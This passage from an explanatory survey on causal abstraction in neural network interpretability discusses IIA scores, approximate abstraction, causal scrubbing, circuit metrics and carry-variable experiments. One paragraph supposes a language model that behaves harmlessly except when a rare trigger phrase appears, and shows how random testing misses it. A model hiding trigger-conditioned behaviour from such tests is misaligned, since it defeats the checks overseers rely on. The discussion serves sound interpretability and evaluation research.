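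For example, take two variables x1 and x2 that can be 0 or 1, each in its own block. Replace them with y1, which is 1 if x1 and x2 differ, and y2, which equals x2. Setting x1 to 0 used to mean writing a fixed value to one block, but now it means reading the current value of y2 and copying it into y1. The circuit that stores the final answer had this problem because the translation that matched it to the pairwise algorithm mixed its two stored values.

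Rewriting within a block therefore changes only the wording of an explanation, while mixing blocks can change its meaning. But the theorem takes the original blocks as given, so researchers can't use it to decide which blocks to start from.

### One reduced network, judged in two ways

We might still choose among the remaining models by brevity. *Causal Mechanism Reduction* (Asiaee, 2026) connects brevity with causal matching by using one reduced network as both a compressed version of the original and a high-level model of it.

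The basic step replaces a neuron with a constant. Suppose a neuron's activation is always close to 2, and a neuron in the next layer multiplies it by 3. Deleting the first neuron and adding 6 to the second neuron's total changes little. The remaining neurons become the high-level variables, and researchers can swap their values in the original and reduced networks and compare the outputs. Researchers don't need to learn an alignment map, so a flexible map can't perform computation that the network itself doesn't.

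Asiaee proves that a small enough compression error guarantees a good causal match. Let D be the average squared change in the output scores that the reduction causes during swaps, added up over all the scores. Let γ be the smallest lead that the winning answer has over the runner-up in the original network. Then:

share of swaps with the same answer ≥ 1 − 4D/γ²

The answer can change only if some score moves by at least half the lead. So if the lead is always at least 2 and D is 0.05, the two networks agree on at least 95% of swaps. The guarantee is weaker when some leads are tiny, because even a small error can then change the answer.

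Choosing which neurons to delete shows how a measure of simplicity can go wrong. A common method deletes the neurons whose activations vary least. But with ReLU, one can multiply a neuron's activation by 10 and divide its outgoing weights by 10 without changing the function the network computes. This makes the neuron's variance 100 times as large, so the method may keep it and delete another. When Asiaee rescaled networks this way, the method chose sets of neurons that overlapped hardly more than random sets would. Multiplying each variance by the squared size of the outgoing weights cancels the effect of rescaling, and this score selected the same neurons every time.

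The better score improved agreement on swaps only slightly. Ordinary accuracy barely distinguished the methods. After retraining, even an image classifier with randomly deleted neurons came within 0.7 percentage points of the original. The reduced network still consists of unlabelled neurons, so it isn't yet an algorithm that people can follow. And because its variables are always neurons of the original, the method can't compare explanations that divide the network up differently.

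### The shortest description of many settings

*Algorithmic causal structure emerging through compression* (Liang, Buchholz and Schölkopf, 2025) uses brevity to choose between models when experiments can't settle the matter. One of its examples is data on health and sleep quality from different countries. The data can be described by how healthy people are in each country and how sleep depends on health, or by how well people sleep in each country and how health depends on sleep. Both descriptions can reproduce the data exactly.

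Suppose there are ten countries, each table takes 100 bits, and sleep depends on health in the same way everywhere. The first description needs ten tables for health and one shared table for sleep, or 1,100 bits. If the way health depends on sleep differs from country to country, the second description needs 20 tables, or 2,000 bits. Liang and colleagues would choose the first and say that health "algorithmically causes" sleep. They prove that under some coding schemes, the shortest description is one in which as few mechanisms as possible change between settings.

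In their 2025 paper on computational explanation, Geiger and colleagues cite the work of Liang and colleagues when they say that compression is closely tied to causal variables. That work gives only limited support to the claim, because Liang and colleagues define this kind of causality by compression. They also say that their setting has no well-defined true answer and that the choice depends on the machine that does the coding. Researchers who study a neural network can run the missing experiments, so they don't need to define causation by brevity.

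Measuring length over many tasks could still break some ties. For example, the pairwise algorithm is as long as the alternative that compares x1 with x3 and x2 with x4. But if the network must also report whether x1 equals x2, the pairwise algorithm already has a variable for that, while the alternative needs another comparison. The pairwise algorithm is then shorter overall and a better first guess, although the network might have learned a separate mechanism for each task.

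### Accept, shorten or test further

One possible response is to accept several explanations. Méloux and colleagues note that uniqueness may not matter if each explanation lets people predict and control the network. They compare this to classical mechanics, whose Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations describe the world in different terms but predict the same results. This works as long as the explanations agree on what would happen under any change someone might make. In the example with two equal inputs, the two pairings lead to opposite conclusions about which input to change.

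Another approach is to choose the shortest model. Méloux and colleagues doubt that one extra part is reason enough to reject a completely different explanation, and they report that simplicity didn't single out one explanation in their experiments. Preferring the shortest model can remove a redundant check from a formula, but it gives no basis for choosing between two neurons that might hold the same variable.

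The remaining option is to require the models to match the network under more interventions, and this seems the best place to start. When two models predict different results for an experiment, running it gives evidence about the network, whereas comparing the models' lengths does not. However, the number of possible combinations of interventions grows quickly with the number of variables, and some combinations put the network into states it never normally reaches. If no reasonable experiment separates two models, and they differ only in wording, one may as well use the shorter.

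A step that looks redundant is worth testing before removing it to shorten the model. Bayat Makou and colleagues mention that language models can contain backup routes, so such a step may take over when another fails. The shorter model would then match the network on every ordinary run but give the wrong result when someone switches off the main route.

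## What an approximate match leaves unexplained

The small equality network passes every swap test because someone chose its weights for that purpose. Networks that learn their own weights rarely match an algorithm so well. For instance, the best match in the early search of BERT covered 383 of 1,000 examples. Researchers usually report a partial match as a single percentage. Its meaning depends on what they count as a failure, which cases they test and how they combine the results.

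### Worst cases and averages

In an exact match, the routes through the network and through the high-level model always lead to the same result. Beckers, Eberhardt and Halpern (2019), in *Approximate Causal Abstraction*, measure how far apart the two results are. For an input u and an intervention i, the error is:

error(u, i) = d( τ(Run(L, u, i)), Run(H, u′, ω(i)) )

Here u′ is the high-level counterpart of the input, and d is a distance between high-level states. H is an approximate abstraction of L with tolerance α if the error is at most α for every input and permitted intervention. A tolerance of 0 gives the exact definition. The choice of d depends on the purpose. For example, someone who wants to predict people's height but not their gender can give errors about gender a weight of zero.

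An example in Geiger and colleagues' *Causal Abstraction* shows what a measure of approximate match can leave out. The low-level model adds two whole numbers. The high-level model uses only multiples of ten, so it rounds both numbers down before adding them. (The published formula uses the remainder sign where it should round down, but the average is the same.) For 23 + 14, the high-level model gives 20 + 10 = 30, which matches the true sum, 37, rounded down. For 27 + 64, it gives 20 + 60 = 80, but the true sum, 91, rounds down to 90.

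Every error in this example is either 0 or 10. It is 10 when the units digits add up to 10 or more, which happens for 45 of the 100 possible pairs of digits. The average error is therefore 4.5, the largest is 10, and the chance of an error that large is 45%. Beckers and colleagues define measures of all three kinds, but none of them indicates that the high-level model is wrong exactly when the units carry. Someone who saw only the average might think the errors were noise, although adding a variable for the carry would remove them all.

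Judging a model by its worst case can also be too strict. One could set a room to an average of 70°F by superheating one corner and freezing the rest. A model that uses the average temperature to predict how people in the room will feel would then be badly wrong, but nobody heats a room that way. Beckers and colleagues therefore let the modeller assign a probability to each low-level way of carrying out a high-level intervention, and average the error over those ways. They still take the worst case over the high-level interventions.

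Geiger and colleagues leave three choices open in their definition of approximate transformation: a function that compares two high-level states, a probability distribution over the interventions to test, and a statistic, such as the mean or the maximum, that turns the comparisons into one number. IIA is the special case that scores 1 if the outputs agree and 0 if they don't, and takes the mean. If the base and the source are always the same input, IIA is the share of inputs on which the network and the algorithm agree.

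| Measure | Inputs | High-level interventions | Ways to carry them out in the network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beckers and colleagues, basic version | worst case | worst case | worst case |
| The same, with probabilities for inputs | average | worst case | worst case |
| The same, with probabilities for ways of intervening too | average | worst case | average |
| Geiger and colleagues, general version | free choice | free choice | free choice |
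| IIA | average | average | average |

### Errors that add up

People often simplify a model in stages, for example by reducing a network to a circuit and then the circuit to an algorithm. Rischel and Weichwald (2021), in *Compositional Abstraction Error and a Category of Causal Models*, show that whether two good approximations in a row always make a good one depends on how one measures the error.

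In one published example, two air conditioners affect the temperature of a room. The first simplification of the model removes one air conditioner's influence, and the second removes the other's as well. Error is measured with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a common measure of how poorly one set of probabilities approximates another. With both air conditioners at the highest setting, the first step has an error of 0.22 and the second an error of 0.39. The error between the original and final models is 1.52, more than twice the sum of the two. The original model gives a 39% chance of a temperature above 1, and the final model gives about 1%. (The published figure is 0.01%, but the formulas in the paper give about 1%.) KL divergence is large when a model assigns a near-zero probability to something fairly common, so two small errors can combine into an arbitrarily large one.

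Rischel and Weichwald use the Jensen–Shannon distance instead, which runs from 0 to 1, and prove that:

error of both steps together ≤ error of the first step + error of the second

For the air conditioners, the errors are 0.20 and 0.22, and the combined error is 0.37. Someone who has compared a circuit with a network, and an algorithm with the circuit, can therefore calculate an upper limit on the algorithm's error without testing the algorithm against the network.

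Rischel and Weichwald's measure takes the worst case over high-level interventions, but it pools the outcomes of the different ways of carrying out each intervention before comparing them with the high-level model's prediction. In the cholesterol example, suppose half of the diets that raise total cholesterol always cause heart disease and the other half never do. A high-level model that predicts disease with a probability of 50% then has an error of zero for this intervention, although it is wrong about the risk of every diet. They expect a large error when the low-level interventions have very different effects, but this holds only if the high-level model doesn't reproduce the pooled outcomes.

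The limit also requires every step to measure distance in the same way. A small difference in activations can mean a large difference in answers. The small equality network outputs 0.01 for "no" and 0 for "yes", so an approximation that is off by only 0.01 can get the answer wrong. Beckers and colleagues prove a bound for approximating the network first and then abstracting from it, but the bound multiplies the low-level error by the largest factor by which abstraction can magnify a difference.

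Errors also accumulate within one algorithm. Suppose an algorithm has ten steps, and each step matches the network in 95% of cases. All ten match in about 60% of cases (0.95¹⁰) if the failures are independent, in 50% if no two steps ever fail on the same case, and in 95% if the steps always fail together. Each step's score is 95% in all three situations, so researchers have to test the steps jointly to claim that a network carries out the whole algorithm.

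### What a high score can hide

IIA depends heavily on how often a swap is supposed to change the answer. Suppose a researcher tests 1,000 swaps, and the algorithm predicts a new answer for only 100 of them. If the swaps copy something irrelevant and so have no effect, they score 90%, which can be higher than the score for swaps that copy the right variable with some noise.

| What the swap does | 900 cases where the answer should stay | 100 cases where it should change | IIA | Average of the two success rates |
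|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 900 right | 0 right | 90% | 50% |
| Copies the variable imperfectly | 800 right | 90 right | 89% | 89% |

Researchers can fix this by testing equal numbers of both kinds of swap or by reporting the two success rates separately. A reader can learn little from an IIA of 90% without knowing what the score would have been with no intervention.

The failures may also be the cases that matter most. Suppose a language model follows a simple, harmless rule except when a prompt contains a certain phrase, which happens in 0.1% of prompts. The rule is 99.9% accurate on average, and a random sample of 1,000 prompts has a 37% chance of containing no exception. In general, if an explanation is wrong in a fraction p of cases, it takes about 3/p random tests to have a 95% chance of finding an error. That is about 300 tests for an error rate of one in a hundred, and three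 million for one in a million.

A worst-case measure would give the rule the worst possible score, which isn't much more helpful, because one odd prompt would count as much as thousands. Geiger and colleagues suggest adapting the measure to how the explanation will be used. For safety reasons, an explanation may need to be perfectly faithful for some kinds of input but can be rougher for others. Researchers can then test the critical inputs more often, if they know in advance which ones those are.

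Another limitation of IIA is that it compares only outputs. A high-level model can contain steps that have no counterpart in the network without lowering its score, as long as those steps don't affect the answer. For example, if a network always gives the same output, every algorithm with that constant output scores 100%, however elaborate its other steps are.

### Tests of the tests

Méloux, Pimentel and colleagues (2026), in *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems*, tested how well such scores distinguish good explanations from bad ones. They assembled ten simulated systems with an accepted high-level explanation, including a gas of particles, a predator-prey population, and an old microprocessor described transistor by transistor. For each system, they also made wrong explanations by altering one of the two models or the map between them, and then tried more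 than thirty scores.

Scores based on interventions were the best at separating right explanations from wrong ones. In six further experiments, the researchers planted faults that don't appear in ordinary runs, or that appear only under particular interventions. None of the scores computed without interventions detected these faults consistently, not even those that reward short descriptions.

IIA detected only two of the six faults, while the researchers' own measure, the causal abstraction error, detected all six. This measure averages the distance between the two routes, as Geiger and colleagues' general definition allows, but it can set several variables at once and compare intermediate variables as well as outputs. It adds noise to the parts of the system that the explanation leaves out, because the researchers expect these parts to make no difference. Without the noise, it missed two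 faults. In most systems it needed about 30 interventions, but for errors that affect a fraction p of cases, the number grew in proportion to 1/p.

The winning measure's designers chose the systems and faults that produced these results. The noise test also has a weakness, which appears in the small equality network. The match with the pairwise algorithm puts the second hidden layer in the leftover cluster. Noise in that layer changes the network's answers, so the test would count against a match that is exact by definition. If an explanation leaves out a part because it has no effect, noise there should make no difference. But if the part is left out because it only passes on the effects of variables that the explanation includes, noise there can change the network's answers.

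Disturbing the left-out parts can also make a good explanation look bad for a different reason. In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied the usual score for circuits, which researchers obtain by keeping the circuit, replacing the signals from the rest of the network with signals from another prompt, averages or zeros, and measuring how close the outputs stay to the original ones. Geng and colleagues tested whether, when two circuits were the same size, the one with the better score also gave the model's own answers more often on new prompts.

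Researchers ran four automatic circuit-finding methods on four tasks in pretrained language models. Depending on the method, the worse circuit got the better score in 13.2% to 24.4% of pairs. The average loss from choosing it was small, at most two percentage points, when the replacement signals came from other prompts. The researchers also made circuits by editing a published one for comparing years. When they scored these using zeros as the replacement signals, the worse circuit got the better score in 53.4% of pairs, and the average loss was 25.5 points.

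Part of the disagreement comes from using two different measures. The main score is based on the KL divergence between the model's probabilities and the circuit's, and the other measure is whether the two give the same answer. When there are two possible answers and the model gives its answer a probability of 0.51 while the circuit gives it 0.49, the divergence is below 0.001, but the circuit's top answer is different. If the model gives its answer 0.99 and the circuit gives it 0.6, the divergence is about 0.46, but the top answer is the same. The right measure depends on whether a researcher cares about the model's confidence or its answers.

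The replacement signals are another part of the cause. A circuit still receives signals from outside it, and when these are unusual, it may score well because it happens to cope with them. Geng and colleagues selected 100 clear cases in which the worse circuit scored better, and restored some of the original signals. This reversed the ranking in 96 of them. They tried up to 50 combinations of signals per case, so some would have worked by luck, but they counted only combinations that also worked on new prompts. In 60 cases, restoring the signals going into about 5% of the eligible components was enough.

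One group of researchers finds that testing an explanation requires disturbing the parts of the network it leaves out, and another finds that doing so can distort the result. A reasonable compromise is to repeat the test with several kinds of replacement and to distrust any ranking that depends on which kind is used. The swaps used in causal abstraction disturb the network less, since they usually change one variable and leave the rest as it was.

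### Causal scrubbing

Another test, causal scrubbing, accepts some explanations that interchange interventions reject, and rejects some that they accept. Lawrence Chan and others introduced it in 2022. Like an interchange intervention, it replaces activations with those from other inputs, but only when the explanation implies that every high-level value will stay the same. If the explanation is right, the network's output should also stay the same. For example, if a neuron stores only whether two items are equal, replacing its activation for A, A with its activation for B, B should not change the output.

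Causal scrubbing is very lenient towards explanations that leave nothing out. Suppose someone claims that, in the small equality network, the first two neurons and the last two neurons each store all four input values, and that the final step uses the last two neurons to look up whether x1 = x2 and the first two to look up whether x3 = x4. This is the wrong way round. But causal scrubbing may replace a neuron's activation only with one from an input that agrees on everything the neuron supposedly stores. Here that must be the same input, so the replacement changes nothing and the explanation passes.

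An interchange intervention exposes the mistake. Suppose the base input is 0, 0, 0, 0 and the source input is 0, 0, 0, 1, and we copy the values of the first two neurons from the source run into the base run. The explanation predicts that the last pair will now count as unequal and the answer will change to "no". In the network, the first two neurons are zero for both inputs, so the answer stays "yes".

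Causal scrubbing is stricter in another respect. If a component affects the output by two routes, causal scrubbing treats it as a separate component for each route and can give these components activations from different inputs. It can therefore test a claim that only one route matters, whereas an ordinary swap changes the component for both routes at once.

IIA checks each swap separately, whereas causal scrubbing compares the average output before and after the replacements, so errors in opposite directions can cancel. If the replacements raise the network's score for the right answer by 1 on half of the prompts and lower it by 1 on the other half, the average stays the same even though every output has changed.

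The methods give the same result for explanations that are exactly right but differ in which errors they allow, so anyone who reports that an explanation "passed" has to name the test. An explanation with very few claims, or one in which everything matters, can pass if the test doesn't check for that flaw.

### What a low score can mean

A low score is just as hard to interpret. Dalton (2026), in *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, looked for the carried 1 in Olmo 3, an open language model with seven billion weights, while it worked out additions in writing. Dalton examined two versions of the model: one from before the last stages of training, which had learned from example answers, and the final one, which had also been trained with rewards for correct answers.

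Dalton used Boundless DAS on pairs of four-digit problems that differed in whether a 1 was carried into a certain column. The pairs were chosen so that swapping the carry should change only one digit of the answer. A swap counted as a success only if the model produced the entire new answer, so a swap with no effect scored 0%. On 64 new pairs, the swap succeeded once in the earlier version (1.6%) and eight times in the final one (12.5%).

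The two versions failed in different ways. In the final version, all the other digits stayed the same in about 90% of cases, so most swaps did very little. In the earlier version they stayed the same in only 62.5% of cases, so the swap often disturbed the calculation without controlling the carry. A single score for both kinds of failure would hide this difference. Scoring each digit separately would be even worse, because a swap that did nothing would get at least three of the four digits right.

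There are several possible reasons for the low scores:

- The model may not use a carry. It might, for instance, estimate the size of the sum and work out the last digits separately.
- The carry may be somewhere else. Dalton searched four of the model's 32 layers, at two points in the written calculation.
- The model may spread the carry over many words, or store it in a form that a rotation can't isolate.
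- The search may have failed to find a rotation that exists. The scores were also low, at 3.1% and 9.4%, on the pairs Dalton used to choose between candidate rotations.

Two further experiments used probes to read the incoming carry. At the end of the prompt, the probes were 71% to 74% accurate, compared with 57% for always guessing the more common value. Two thirds of the way through the written calculation, they did little better than guessing. Some information about the carry was therefore present, but perhaps not at every point where the model might need it.

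Dalton also copied the complete activations in a late layer for the eight tokens just before the relevant column, but this never produced the new answer in 64 pairs. Copying complete activations would transfer the carry whether its encoding was linear or not, so a non-linear encoding within those tokens can't explain the failure. It seems more likely that the model obtains the carry from elsewhere, perhaps from the digits or from what it has already written. But DAS was applied to a different layer, so this doesn't settle why DAS failed.

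Dalton concludes only that these methods don't give reliable control of the carry, and that the experiments don't show which of the possible reasons is right. A high score wouldn't have been conclusive either, since the carry variable that seemed to work in Llama was probably a parasite.

### Different algorithms for different inputs

A score in the middle, say 60%, could mean that the network follows an algorithm loosely on all inputs, or that it follows the algorithm exactly on 60% of inputs and does something else on the rest. IIA alone can't distinguish these two cases.

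In 2025, Theodora-Mara Pîslar, Sara Magliacane and Atticus Geiger proposed a method for the second kind of case. They combine several simple algorithms and learn which to use for each input. They fine-tuned GPT-2 Small on two toy tasks and found that a combination described the network more accurately than a single algorithm did.

The method may also leave some inputs unexplained, which creates a trade-off between accuracy and coverage. For example, a combination might cover every input with an IIA of 80%, or 70% of the inputs with an IIA of 95%. Pîslar and colleagues treat the share of inputs covered as the strength of the hypothesis, and look for the strongest hypothesis that reaches a required accuracy. This is more informative than a single average because it shows how much of the network's behaviour the explanation covers.

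A combination of algorithms explains more than its parts only if there is an intelligible reason why an input belongs to one algorithm and not another. For example, the network might add the first two numbers first when they are small. If we can only assign inputs by listing them, the combination starts to resemble a lookup table. With enough algorithms and no limit on how we assign them to inputs, we can fit almost anything.

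### When a less accurate model explains more

Scientists have long explained things with models they know to be slightly wrong. According to the ideal gas law, the pressure of a fixed amount of gas in a closed container is proportional to its temperature. No real gas obeys this exactly, but Beckers and colleagues point out that the law is useful for understanding and controlling real gases. They describe it as an approximation, which assumes that the molecules collide without friction, followed by an abstraction, which replaces the molecules' individual energies with a single number, the temperature.

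The ideal gas law explains the behavior of gases despite its errors, partly because physicists understand those errors. Real molecules take up space and attract each other, which matters more when a gas is dense, so physicists know where to expect the law to fail and in which direction. Researchers who report an interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) of 95% seldom have a comparable account of the failures. Their explanation would be much better if they could add that the remaining 5% are, for example, prompts with very long numbers, and say why long numbers cause trouble.

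An approximate model can explain a network better than an exact one. Suppose a network adds two-digit numbers column by column, but in 81 of the 8,100 possible sums it drops the carried 1. For 29 + 39, it gives 58. The ordinary algorithm for addition predicts 99% of the network's answers, and adding a list of the 81 exceptions would raise this to 100%. But 58 would then be the expected output for 29 + 39, whereas with the ordinary algorithm we can call it an error, identify the step that failed and ask why.

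The list would improve the IIA score because IIA doesn't penalize exceptions, but the two-part score that Wilkenfeld borrows from statistics counts the bits needed to describe them. It takes about 13 bits to pick out one sum among 8,100 and nearly 8 bits to give the answer, so the whole list takes about 1,700 bits. If the 81 sums have nothing in common, that is a lot of description for a gain of one percentage point. But there are also exactly 81 sums in which both numbers end in 9. If those are the ones that fail, a single short rule covers them all, and it belongs in the explanation because it describes part of how the network carries. Favoring brevity therefore separates a pattern in the errors from a mere list of them, which causal matching doesn't do.

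Calling the 58 an error assumes that the network was carrying out the ordinary algorithm and made a mistake. It might instead have used some other method that usually gives the same answers. If the network has a variable for the carry, researchers can help decide between the two by copying in that variable's value from a sum in which the network carried correctly. If the answer changes from 58 to 68, the rest of the algorithm was working and only the carry was missing. If it doesn't change, the network probably reached 58 in some other way, and the ordinary algorithm was the wrong explanation for that sum.
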